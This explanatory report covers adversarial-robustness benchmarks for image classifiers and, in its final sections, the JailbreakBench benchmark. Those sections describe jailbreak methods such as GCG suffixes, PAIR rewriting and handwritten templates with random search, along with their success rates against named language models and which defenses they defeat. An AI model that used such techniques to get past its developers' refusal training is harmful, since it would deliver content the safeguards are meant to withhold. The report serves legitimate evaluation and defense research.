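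The formula predicted that robust accuracy would keep rising slowly and then level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Matching the team's estimate of human robust accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. The team concluded that progress would need better training algorithms and architectures, since relying on scale alone would be impractical.

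That last estimate extends the formula to about a billion times the computing used for the record network, far beyond anything the team could check. It also assumes WideResNets and the training methods of 2024. Wu and colleagues' transformer is some evidence that another architecture can do better, although it scored only 1.26 points higher. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formula to results from 40 steps of PGD to save time, and PGD usually gives robust accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack. Their short-range finding is more useful, and they confirmed it by training the networks they had chosen with the formula.

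### Pictures that no longer show their original label

Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within the 8/255 limit sometimes changed a picture's correct label, which might explain why their formula leveled off below 100%.

Under AutoAttack, their best network mislabeled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including 632 that it also mislabeled without an attack. Three members of the team labeled the attacked versions of all 2,629, rated their confidence as high or low, and then did the same for the originals. On average they were 25% less accurate on the attacked images. The language model GPT-4 also labeled the attacked images and got 44% right.

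The people got about 64% of the attacked pictures right on average. Assuming they would also have correctly labeled the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the level at which the formula predicted networks would stop improving.

The team counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four labelers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most labelers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced what looked like an object from another class. The rest no longer showed any object clearly.

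RobustBench counts all of these as the network's errors. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a dog to people as well, the network still loses a point for answering "dog". When the team removed the 727 invalid pictures, their network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated score for people rose from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The corrected score is rough. Only three people took part, all of them authors, and they looked for invalid pictures only among the network's failures, so removing those pictures could only raise its score. The pictures had also been made to fool this network, so the study does not measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them. The close match between the formula's limit and the human estimate may be partly chance.

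Other research supports this effect. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that small ℓ2 changes could fool people on larger ImageNet pictures, and that attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Attacks on ordinary networks often work by changing patterns that people can't see, while attacks on robust networks have to alter features that people also use. As networks improve, invalid pictures are therefore likely to become a larger problem and make small differences near the top of the leaderboard harder to interpret. Bartoldson and colleagues suggested removing such pictures from the benchmark or designing attacks that produce only valid ones.

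### A quiet leaderboard

In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ changes listed 98 robust models. Of these, 19 came from papers dated 2018 or 2019, 25 from 2020, 23 from 2021, 17 from 2022, 4 from 2023, 10 from 2024 and none from later years. The CIFAR-100 table listed 38 robust models, also none later than 2024. In July 2026 Bunzel counted 186 models across these two tables and the tables for CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 changes and ImageNet with ℓ∞ changes, and also found none newer than 2024.

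Maintenance of the software continued somewhat longer. As of August 2025, the code had last changed on March 31 of that year. Croce and colleagues also released the software on PyPI, the main site for distributing Python programs, in March 2025 and updated it in April.

Some recent work on robust classifiers is missing from RobustBench, which relies on designers to submit their defenses. Wu and colleagues' transformer, for example, would have taken first place but was not listed in April 2026. The leaderboard covers work up to 2024 well but is incomplete after that. The computation required for training may also have discouraged newcomers. The latest gains came largely from using more of it, and few groups can devote 10²¹ operations to 32-by-32-pixel images.

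Anyone can download AutoAttack and run it on their own network without submitting it to the leaderboard, as Wu, Yu and Habibi and their colleagues all did, and compare the result with a published score. Results obtained this way lack the maintainers' independent check and the open invitation to submit stronger attacks.

### Accuracy lost on ordinary pictures

RobustBench shows the clean accuracy of every model but ranks them by robust accuracy. Niklas Bunzel, a researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute SIT in Darmstadt, argued that readers also need to know how accurate a model without adversarial training would be. A clean accuracy of 84% could mean a loss of 2 points or 10, and a company might accept only the smaller loss.

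VanillaBench calculates this loss by subtracting an ordinary model's accuracy from a robust model's clean accuracy. The result depends heavily on the choice of ordinary model. Bunzel used several, including one with the same architecture as the robust model and the one with the best result for each dataset on Papers with Code, a site that collected published results. The table gives averages over all robust models on the leaderboard, with gaps in percentage points.

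| Dataset and limit | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
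| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

Comparing an adversarially trained model with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best ordinary model usually has a different and more accurate architecture. Comparing it with an ordinary model of similar architecture is more informative, but less exact than it appears. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, which had used different training methods. For 94 of the 184 models he could match, he had to use a related architecture. For example, he paired the WideResNet-70-16 with a much smaller WideResNet-40-8. Only ten of the CIFAR-100 models have an exact match.

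The averages also include many old or broken defenses that nobody would choose today. The largest loss on CIFAR-10, 54.77 points, comes from a network trained to make its robustness provable, which labels only 44.73% of unmodified pictures correctly. In return, its robust accuracy is known to lie between 32.24%, the share of test images covered by proofs, and 32.64%, the share it still labels correctly under AutoAttack.

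For someone choosing a model now, the strongest ones are a better guide. The ten CIFAR-10 models with the highest scores under AutoAttack at the ℓ∞ limit have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. The corresponding gaps are 21.21 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet. (Bunzel ranked models by their AutoAttack scores, so he put MeanSparse first, although a stronger attack had moved it to second place on the leaderboard.)

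Bunzel wrote that RobustBench provides no ordinary models for comparison, but its CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tables each include one. The CIFAR-10 model is a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. On clean images, Bartoldson and colleagues' network is only 1.10 points less accurate than that model, but 5.82 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Their network mislabels 632 of 10,000 pictures, compared with 50 for the best ordinary model.

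The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has been narrowing. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%, while the best ordinary result rose only from 87.54% to 91.00%. A team can also give up some robustness to recover clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit, an ensemble by Bai and colleagues has the highest clean accuracy of any robust model, 95.23%, and a robust accuracy of 68.06%. Wang and colleagues' network is about 2 points less accurate on clean pictures and 2.6 points more robust. Which is better depends on how often the user expects attacks, so a single ranking can't determine it.

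### Other changes and other pictures

A RobustBench score applies only to one type and size of image change. The leaderboard's results for common corruptions show that robustness to one type of change carries over unevenly to others. According to the tables in Croce and colleagues' documentation, the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 averaged 73.46% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. A larger network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ changes scored 82.82%, and one they trained against ℓ2 changes scored 88.23%. The best model, built specifically for corrupted pictures, scored 92.78%.

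On ImageNet, by contrast, an ordinary 50-layer network scored 39.48% on corrupted pictures, while a wider network trained against ℓ∞ changes scored 36.09%. In May 2022 Croce and colleagues added a more realistic set of ImageNet corruptions, which uses the three-dimensional layout of a scene to simulate effects such as camera movement and poor focus. They noted that existing models might have become too closely adapted to the older set.

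An attacker can also make changes that ℓp limits describe poorly, such as rotating a picture or shifting its colors. A model that ranks high against ℓ∞ changes may be weak against these attacks, which its RobustBench score does not measure. MultiRobustBench, a separate leaderboard, covers attacks outside the ℓp limits.

Lorenz and colleagues made two other objections in 2021. First, the changes that AutoAttack makes to images are easy to detect, so a system with a detector could reject many of the altered images. This is a fair criticism of using the score to forecast real attacks, but a weaker one of using it to measure the classifier, which AutoAttack tests without a detector. AutoAttack is also not designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about a detector would try to fool it too, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they broke the detectors of Roth and Yin.

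Their second objection was that results on low-resolution datasets such as CIFAR-10 may not apply to larger pictures. RobustBench's own tables give this some support. The top five models for CIFAR-10 are all WideResNets or variations on them, while the top three for ImageNet all use a transformer called Swin-L. Peng and colleagues' modified WideResNet ranks fourth on CIFAR-10, but a version for ImageNet ranks 17th there. Data explains part of the difference, since Wu and colleagues' transformer also did well on CIFAR-10 once it had enough generated images. Even so, the CIFAR-10 table would have been a poor guide to choosing an architecture for large pictures.

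Croce and colleagues defended ℓp tests mainly by pointing to other uses for the networks that do well on them. Their documentation cites research in which such networks were easier to interpret, adapted better to new tasks, or resisted types of change that were not in their training. It also cites uses in security and in training image generators. They invited other researchers to propose further threat models for the leaderboard. The cited benefits are good reasons to keep studying networks that resist ℓp changes, but they don't show that the network with the highest score is the safest one to deploy.

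## Defenses that AutoAttack overrated and the attacks that corrected it, 2021–2026

For most models on RobustBench, nobody has published an attack that does noticeably better than AutoAttack. In April 2026, RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table listed the same accuracy under AutoAttack as under the best known attack for 82 of its 98 robust models. For another 12, the two figures differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, usually because the designers had also run the MultiTargeted attack. The remaining four had gaps of more than one point.

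| Model | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy | Attack that lowered the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts |
| Neural ODE network | 71.28% | 64.20% | Pictures altered to fool a simpler network |
| MeanSparse on Peng's network | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with substitute gradients |
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson's network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with substitute gradients |

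Equal figures are weak evidence that AutoAttack was right, because they may only mean that nobody has tried a tailored attack on the model. The table also leaves out AutoAttack's largest errors, which involve defenses that break the leaderboard's admission rules or are missing from it for other reasons.

### Extra computation on each picture

Test-time defenses do extra work before they label a picture, such as searching for a cleaned-up version of it or adjusting the network to suit it. In 2022 Croce, Hein and colleagues re-tested a range of these defenses. None significantly improved on a good fixed network, and some weakened the underlying network while making it slower to run. RobustBench's rule against solving an optimization problem for each picture keeps many such defenses off the leaderboard.

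RobustBench admitted Kang and colleagues' Neural ODE network, which contains a block that computes its output by numerically solving a differential equation. The designers chose an equation whose solutions settle toward stable points, which should cancel small changes to the input. They started from Rebuffi and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, whose best known robust accuracy is 66.56%. AutoAttack measured 71.28% for the new network, so the block seemed to add almost 5 points.

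The correction came from a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. Auto-PGD altered pictures to fool Rebuffi's network, which lacks the block, and many of them also fooled Kang's network. Together with AutoAttack's own successes, these pictures reduced the accuracy of Kang's network to 64.20%, more than 2 points below Rebuffi's. The block had made adversarial examples hard for AutoAttack to find but had not removed them. Thermometer encoding had failed in the same way in 2018, when pictures made on another model lowered its accuracy more than a direct attack did.

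Diffusion purification takes more computation. It adds random noise to a picture, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Weili Nie and colleagues published a version in 2022. The noise was meant to drown out the attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model was meant to restore a natural picture.

An attack on the whole system must compute a gradient through every denoising step, and errors in that computation can make the gradient a poor guide for changing the image. Earlier tests had used inaccurate gradients and had purified each attacked image only once, even though the noise makes the answer vary from run to run and an attacker can resubmit the same image.

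A 2025 re-evaluation corrected both faults, which had made the defense look stronger, and the defense's robustness collapsed. The researchers also proved that gradient-based attacks on such a system in effect target the diffusion model instead of the classifier. The attacker's changes steer the denoising, so the "purified" picture can itself be adversarial. A majority vote over many purified copies restored some robustness, but a further attack defeated the vote too.

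### Ensemble everything everywhere

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's defense "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines several older ideas. It makes copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them to the network together. It then takes predictions from several layers of the network, not only the last, and merges them with a rule called CrossMax.

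CrossMax is meant to keep a few fooled layers from determining the prediction. It first shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's highest score is zero. It then shifts each class's scores so that the class's highest score across layers is also zero. Finally, it takes each class's k-th highest score across layers, with k = 3 in the released code. The following example uses three layers, two classes and k = 2.

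| Layer | Cat, dog (original scores) | Cat, dog (after both shifts) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3 | 0, −2 |
| Second | 4, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Third (fooled) | 1, 9 | −8, 0 |

The second-highest shifted score is 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so CrossMax chooses cat. Averaging the original scores would give 3.3 for cat and 5 for dog, so the fooled layer would have made the answer dog. But CrossMax also makes the defense harder to attack with gradients, because each class's final score depends on only a few of the layers' scores, and a small change to the picture can switch which ones.

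Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They had not released their larger networks, so Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained their own with the official code for *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. These networks scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, matching the figures in the designers' code repository. The team included Croce and Hein, as well as Carlini and Tramèr, who had argued in 2020 that a fixed test was not enough.

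The defense had seemed more credible than most because of how its adversarial examples looked. When an attack started from a blank picture and optimized it for "cat," cat-like features appeared. Robust networks often behave this way, and the result also suggested that the attack was getting useful gradients. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a network can have meaningful-looking gradients and still have little robustness. ME-Net, one of the defenses broken in 2020, was an earlier example.

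Two existing checks would have exposed the problem. The first, plotting the loss around a picture, showed a surface full of spikes that became much smoother when the team fixed the random choices. In the second, by Zimmermann and colleagues, the tester retrains the network's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack from the original evaluation. A sound attack should find an adversarial example every time, but this one succeeded on only 60% of the pictures.

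Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages. The table shows accuracy on 100 test pictures, averaged over ten runs because the defense is random.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
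| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Tailored Auto-PGD with 1,000 steps | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Both tailored attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Even plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps helped it cope with the randomness. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from an attack that replaced CrossMax with an ordinary average, made adversarial examples on that simplified copy, and used them against the real defense. A similar attack had worked against the Neural ODE network, also by leaving out the part that obstructed the gradients.

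The tailored version of Auto-PGD, one of AutoAttack's components, left the model with almost the same accuracy as the best PGD attack did. It used an existing option, off by default, that lets the search move up to three times the allowed distance from the original picture at first and then gradually pulls it back within the limit. AutoAttack clearly failed when used alone, but this did not put a wrong score on RobustBench, whose rules exclude randomized defenses.

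### MeanSparse

MeanSparse is deterministic and has no optimization loop, so it raised a harder problem for the leaderboard. It adds an operator to a network that has already had adversarial training. The operator replaces each internal value, or feature, with that feature's average if the two are close, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If a feature averages 2.0 and the threshold is 0.3, every value from 1.7 to 2.3 becomes 2.0, while 2.4 stays as it is. The designers argued that these small variations contribute little to accuracy but give attackers a lot to exploit.

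Within that band, the operator's output is constant and its gradient is zero, as on the steps of thermometer encoding. Features outside the band still pass gradients back, so the network as a whole satisfies RobustBench's first rule. AutoAttack could therefore make progress, but without gradients from the flattened features.

On Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the operator appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.08 points. According to RobustBench, the lower figure of 73.10% comes from both versions of Auto-PGD combined with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the substitute-gradient method that Athalye and colleagues had used against thermometer encoding.

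The same reversal appears in every track that lists MeanSparse. The table's figures come from RobustBench's CIFAR tables and Croce and colleagues' documentation, except the AutoAttack result for Swin-L, which comes from the designers.

| Dataset and limit | Network underneath | Without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
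| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | – | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Swin-L | 59.56% | 59.64% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | – | 58.22% |

The leaderboard lists Auto-PGD with BPDA as the source of the three lower CIFAR ℓ∞ figures. The documentation gives only final results for the ℓ2 and ImageNet models, though the same attack probably produced them. Some of the differences are small, such as the 0.26 points on ConvNeXt-L, which amount to 13 of the 5,000 test images and are little evidence that the operator does harm. But no gain remains in any of the six cases.

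The public record doesn't show who ran the attack. In a submission thread on GitHub (2024), an account apparently belonging to one of MeanSparse's designers submitted models on August 16, 2024, and a maintainer promised three days later to look at them. The leaderboard's notes usually credit "the original evaluation" when a lower figure comes from a designer's own tests. The notes on MeanSparse don't, so the maintainers may have found the problem while checking the submission, though the designers could also have run the attack themselves at that stage.

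AutoAttack's automatic warning flags the Neural ODE and k-winners-take-all results as potentially unreliable, but neither of the MeanSparse results, so Square Attack evidently added little to the gradient-based attacks on the MeanSparse models. The leaderboard lists reliability as unknown for another 31 models in the main CIFAR-10 table, mostly older ones.

### Decoy classes

AutoAttack can also fail even when the gradients are sound, if it optimizes for the wrong goal. In 2024 Yanyun Wang and colleagues proposed a defense that gives a network two outputs for every class, a real one and a "dummy," so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. During training, the network learns to assign ordinary pictures to the real classes and adversarial examples to the dummy paired with the correct class. In use, a program converts each dummy back to its real class, so "dummy cat" counts as "cat."

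Suppose that an attacked picture of a cat scores 3 for cat, 6 for dummy cat and 5 for dog. AutoAttack normally looks for any output that exceeds the correct one, and dummy cat does. But the program converts the answer back to "cat," so the attack has achieved nothing. With K real classes and correct class y, a real success requires

max over i ∉ {y, y+K} of zᵢ > max(z_y, z_{y+K})

In the example, dog has to score above 6. An attack that only lowers cat's score relative to the best alternative tends to push the picture toward dummy cat, where the network was trained to send it.

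Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, changed the goal. Their attack raises the sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the real class and one for its dummy:

L = α · CE(z/s, y) + (1 − α) · CE(z/s, y+K)

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_{y+K})))

Here s is the gap between the two highest logits. Dividing by it removes the effect of the logits' scale, as in AutoAttack's DLR loss. The weight α makes the attack focus more on the real class or the dummy, whichever scores higher. With c = 2, which was close to the best value in one experiment, a dummy that scores one point above the real class gets 88% of the weight.

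A simpler repair would be to replace each pair of outputs with the higher of the two and run AutoAttack on those scores. AutoAttack's usual rule for judging whether an attack succeeded would then be correct, but the gradient would jump from one output to the other whenever their order changed. Yu and colleagues tested a similarly abrupt switch by making c very large, and it worked less well than smooth weighting. Their results don't show how much merging alone would reduce AutoAttack's error.

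They tested the dummy classes with three forms of adversarial training. The last column gives results against the strongest version of DAWA, which takes 1,000 steps and also targets specific wrong classes.

| Dataset and training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
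| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency | 72.29% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

AutoAttack overstated every network's robustness by at least 10 points. On the first network, DAWA beat AutoAttack's final result after three steps. A figure in the same paper gives slightly different numbers for this defense, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under DAWA, so the decimals aren't very reliable, but the gap is about 30 points in both cases.

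Carlini and Wagner's loss was the least effective against the first network, leaving 73.03% accuracy, compared with 62.71% for ordinary PGD. This fits the explanation, because that loss directly raises the highest wrong output, which is usually the dummy.

Yu and colleagues describe the defense as strategically exploiting the standard test, but its designers had another reason for the dummies. Ordinary adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy because it forces a network to give a picture and its altered version the same label, and the dummies relax that requirement. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 did reach almost 90%, but even the best of the three CIFAR-10 networks kept only 39.83% robust accuracy. An ordinary 18-layer network, as deep as those in DAWA's tuning experiments, scores 52.48% on RobustBench without any added images.

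Dummy classes appear to satisfy all three admission rules because they don't rely on randomness, zero gradients or optimization. This makes them a better counterexample to the rules than the random defenses are. AutoAttack treats the highest output as the classifier's answer, but the rules don't require classifiers to work that way. A fourth rule could require this, or require designers to merge the classifier's outputs before testing.

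### Faulty code in defenses and attacks

Sabre, a defense against adversarial examples, was presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found signs of masked gradients in its evaluation and traced them to a bug in the code. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's designers responded by adding a component that their paper had not described. The new version had a second bug, and correcting one more line brought its robust accuracy below the baseline's.

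A standard attack can't prevent this kind of mistake if the designers connect it to their model incorrectly. The RobustBench maintainers reduce the risk by running the attack themselves, but they could still miss an error in the network's code because they would run the same code.

Bugs in an attack can also make a defense look weaker than it is. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' study of "Ensemble everything everywhere" ran several attacks in succession, but its code measured each attack's change from the previous attack's output instead of from the original picture. After ten stages, a color value could have moved by 80/255, ten times the limit. Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug. Zhang's team then combined its results with those of Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had separately evaluated the defense and also found it weak.

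Zhang and colleagues saved the altered pictures from the corrected version of their PGD attack to disk and checked them with a separate program. Such checks also matter for RobustBench's second column, because the lowest figure is the best estimate only if every attack stayed within the limit. Unlike a failed attack, a successful one leaves evidence that anyone can check. A short program can measure how much each picture was changed and run the original network on it to get its label.

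### How well the second column works

RobustBench's correction of MeanSparse is good evidence for having two columns. On AutoAttack results alone, the method would have ranked above the network it was built on. The leaderboard instead ranks it below that network and shows both results, with a note on the attack that led to the correction. Croce and colleagues had encouraged outside evaluations partly because they expected designers to adapt their defenses too closely to AutoAttack.

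The leaderboard's second column could not correct the AutoAttack score of the dummy-classes defense because the leaderboard doesn't list that defense. The correction came about a year and a half later, in a separate paper.

The failures show that a high AutoAttack score isn't enough to establish that a new kind of defense works. This is consistent with Croce and Hein's original claim that AutoAttack is a minimal test. For ordinary networks with adversarial training, the stronger attacks listed on RobustBench have changed scores by only about a tenth of a point or less. An AutoAttack score is therefore more trustworthy when the defense changes only how the network learns than when it adds a new operator, random step or output rule.

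### Can software find these attacks?

The second column depends on people who are willing to attack other researchers' defenses, and a shortage of such people had already limited Robust ML. Automated attacks could ease that shortage. Zhang and colleagues broke "Ensemble everything everywhere" without new techniques, and they describe such work as mainly applying known methods thoroughly. A program can easily try some of what they did, such as taking more PGD steps, averaging more gradients and changing the loss. Yao and colleagues had automated that kind of search in 2021.

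Deciding what to simplify is harder, because the attacker has to recognize that CrossMax or the MeanSparse operator is blocking the gradients and then replace it with something that still resembles the defense. With dummy classes, the attacker has to notice how the program converts outputs into answers. The attacker can see all of this in the code, so *AutoAdvExBench*, the 2025 benchmark in which language models attack published defenses, is a more relevant test than a search over settings.

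The agents did far better on defenses written as exercises than on researchers' original code, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from untidy research code. Even so, the ensemble of agents broke about 19 of the researchers' defenses, more than the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues broke by hand in 2020. The agents used language models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are much better at working with unfamiliar code, so agents would probably do better now.

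Agents could be especially useful for the 82 CIFAR-10 models whose two scores are equal. The maintainers could check the altered pictures with a separate program, as Zhang and colleagues did, instead of trusting an agent's account of its attack. If the agent failed, the score would still be an upper bound, but it would have withstood at least one attempt to tailor an attack to the model.

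## Jailbreak benchmarks modelled on RobustBench, 2024–2026

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture that an attacker has changed within a fixed limit, and the attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels it. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model produce output its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker may write any text, and a judge has to decide whether the model's answer counts as a success.

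Two groups tried to standardize jailbreak testing in 2024. The group that built JailbreakBench included five of RobustBench's eight authors. HarmBench came from a US-led group that treated jailbreaks as a different problem from adversarial images.

### From RobustBench to JailbreakBench

In their NeurIPS 2021 paper, Croce and colleagues wrote that RobustBench's structure and principles should also apply outside image classification, for example in language processing. They thought this would take expertise they lacked, so they invited researchers from other fields to contribute.

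*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a jailbreak benchmark modelled on RobustBench, with a public leaderboard. Five of its twelve authors had worked on RobustBench: Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce, Edoardo Debenedetti, Nicolas Flammarion and Vikash Sehwag. Croce had since moved to EPFL and Debenedetti to ETH Zurich, and none of the authors was from Tübingen. Six of the others worked at the University of Pennsylvania. The twelfth, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, had led the 2020 study that broke thirteen image defenses with tailored attacks.

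Chao and colleagues credit RobustBench with giving image classification a unified platform for testing models and tracking the best results, and they built their leaderboard website from its code. They write that a similar platform for language models faces new difficulties, including the lack of a standard definition of a valid jailbreak.

JailbreakBench argued that research on jailbreaks had no clear standard of practice and that papers calculated costs and success rates in ways that could not be compared. It also argued that many results were impossible to reproduce, because researchers had withheld their prompts or attacked commercial models that kept changing.

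### Requests, rules and stored prompts

For a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, Chao and colleagues define the attacker's task as follows:

find P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

G is a harmful request, P is the prompt the attacker sends, and LLM(P) is the model's answer. Nothing here limits P the way ε limits changes to an image.

The benchmark has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, such as malware, fraud and disinformation. The team wrote 55 of them and took 18 from AdvBench, an older collection, and 27 from a 2023 competition whose requests HarmBench later included. The team decided against reusing all of AdvBench because several dozen of its roughly 500 requests repeat essentially the same question about bombs, and a text model can't fulfil others, such as one for a music video. Another 100 harmless requests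 on similar topics test whether models refuse too much.

The threat model is looser than RobustBench's. Attackers may have full access to the model, may only send it prompts, or may reuse prompts they developed on another model, and each entry is labelled with the type of access. They may add text of any length, but they may not change the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, or write the beginning of the model's answer. All models generate the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step, so a model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. Answers stop after 150 tokens by default.

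For each attack, the benchmark stores the prompts, the model's answers, the judge's decisions and details such as the number of queries. Many researchers had kept jailbreak prompts private for fear of misuse, and a website that collected them had gone offline. Chao and colleagues argued that the code for most attacks was already public, that a search engine could find most of the information requested, and that developers could use the prompts to train models to resist such attacks. They showed the prompts to leading AI companies before publishing them.

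### Choosing the judge

The team compared six automatic judges on 300 examples. They made 200 of these by running three kinds of attack on AdvBench requests, and took 100 harmless ones from another dataset. Three experts labeled each attack result, and the majority label counted as correct.

Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, which the team instructed to act as a judge, agreed with the human labels on 90.7% of the examples. GPT-4 also exceeded 90%. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, reached 87.7%, HarmBench's judge 78.3% and the original Llama Guard 72.0%. A simple set of rules agreed only 56.0% of the time. Early results had favored the original Llama Guard, so the choice of test examples evidently affects how the judges rank.

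Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B over GPT-4 as the judge because anyone can download it and it doesn't change. GPT-4 was expensive to query, and OpenAI could alter it at any time. They barred attacks and defenses from using the judge, so that nobody could optimize prompts to fool it. They also reserved the right to inspect submissions by hand for answers the judge had wrongly counted as jailbreaks.

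A judge with a 90.7% agreement rate makes about 28 errors in 300 examples, so a difference of a few points between two attacks on JailbreakBench may come from the judge's errors. RobustBench has no comparable source of error, since a program can check exactly whether a classifier's label is wrong.

### First attack results

The team began with four attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters to append to the request. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. JB-Chat is a popular handwritten template. The fourth attack combines a handwritten template with an appended string found by random search. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion had developed it after using random search against image classifiers in Square Attack.

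The table gives each attack's success rate on the 100 harmful requests.

| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| JB-Chat | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

The Llama-2 column shows that, as with image classifiers, testing with too few attacks can make a model look robust when it isn't. Llama-2 was almost immune to the first three attacks, but the fourth succeeded on 90 of 100 requests. The average success rate across the four attacks is 23% against Llama-2 and 82% against Vicuna, but an attacker who could choose the best attack would succeed on at least 90% of requests against either model.

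The attacks also differed greatly in how many strings they tried. GCG tried 512 candidate strings in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 per request. Random search averaged 2 queries on Vicuna and 25 on Llama-2, but these figures exclude the work of designing the template and finding a good starting string.

Success rates also depended on the requests. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 83% of the AdvBench requests but only 58% of those the team had written. Chao and colleagues suggest that GCG succeeded less often than in earlier papers because they used harder requests and a stricter judge.

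### Defenses and refusals

To test the defenses, the team took prompts that had worked on each unprotected model and sent them to the same model with a defense added. The table shows results for the strongest attack, the template with random search.

| Defense | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 88% | 73% | 61% | 70% |
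| SmoothLLM (random changes to characters in ten copies) | 68% | 0% | 4% | 56% |
| Removing words not in a dictionary | 91% | 0% | 11% | 46% |
| Erase-and-Check (deleting parts and checking the rest) | 24% | 25% | 8% | 10% |
| Replacing some words with synonyms | 2% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

These figures probably overstate how well the defenses work. Carlini had criticized DEEPSEC for reusing attacks in the same way. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their test is possibly the simplest kind and that attacks designed for each defense might work better.

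The synonym defense gives each word only a 5% chance of being replaced, yet it cut the attack's success on Vicuna from 89% to 2%. The stored prompts may have depended on exact wording, in which case an attacker who knew about the defense could look for prompts that still work after small changes. The benchmark's software makes such attacks easier to develop because it includes working versions of the defenses.

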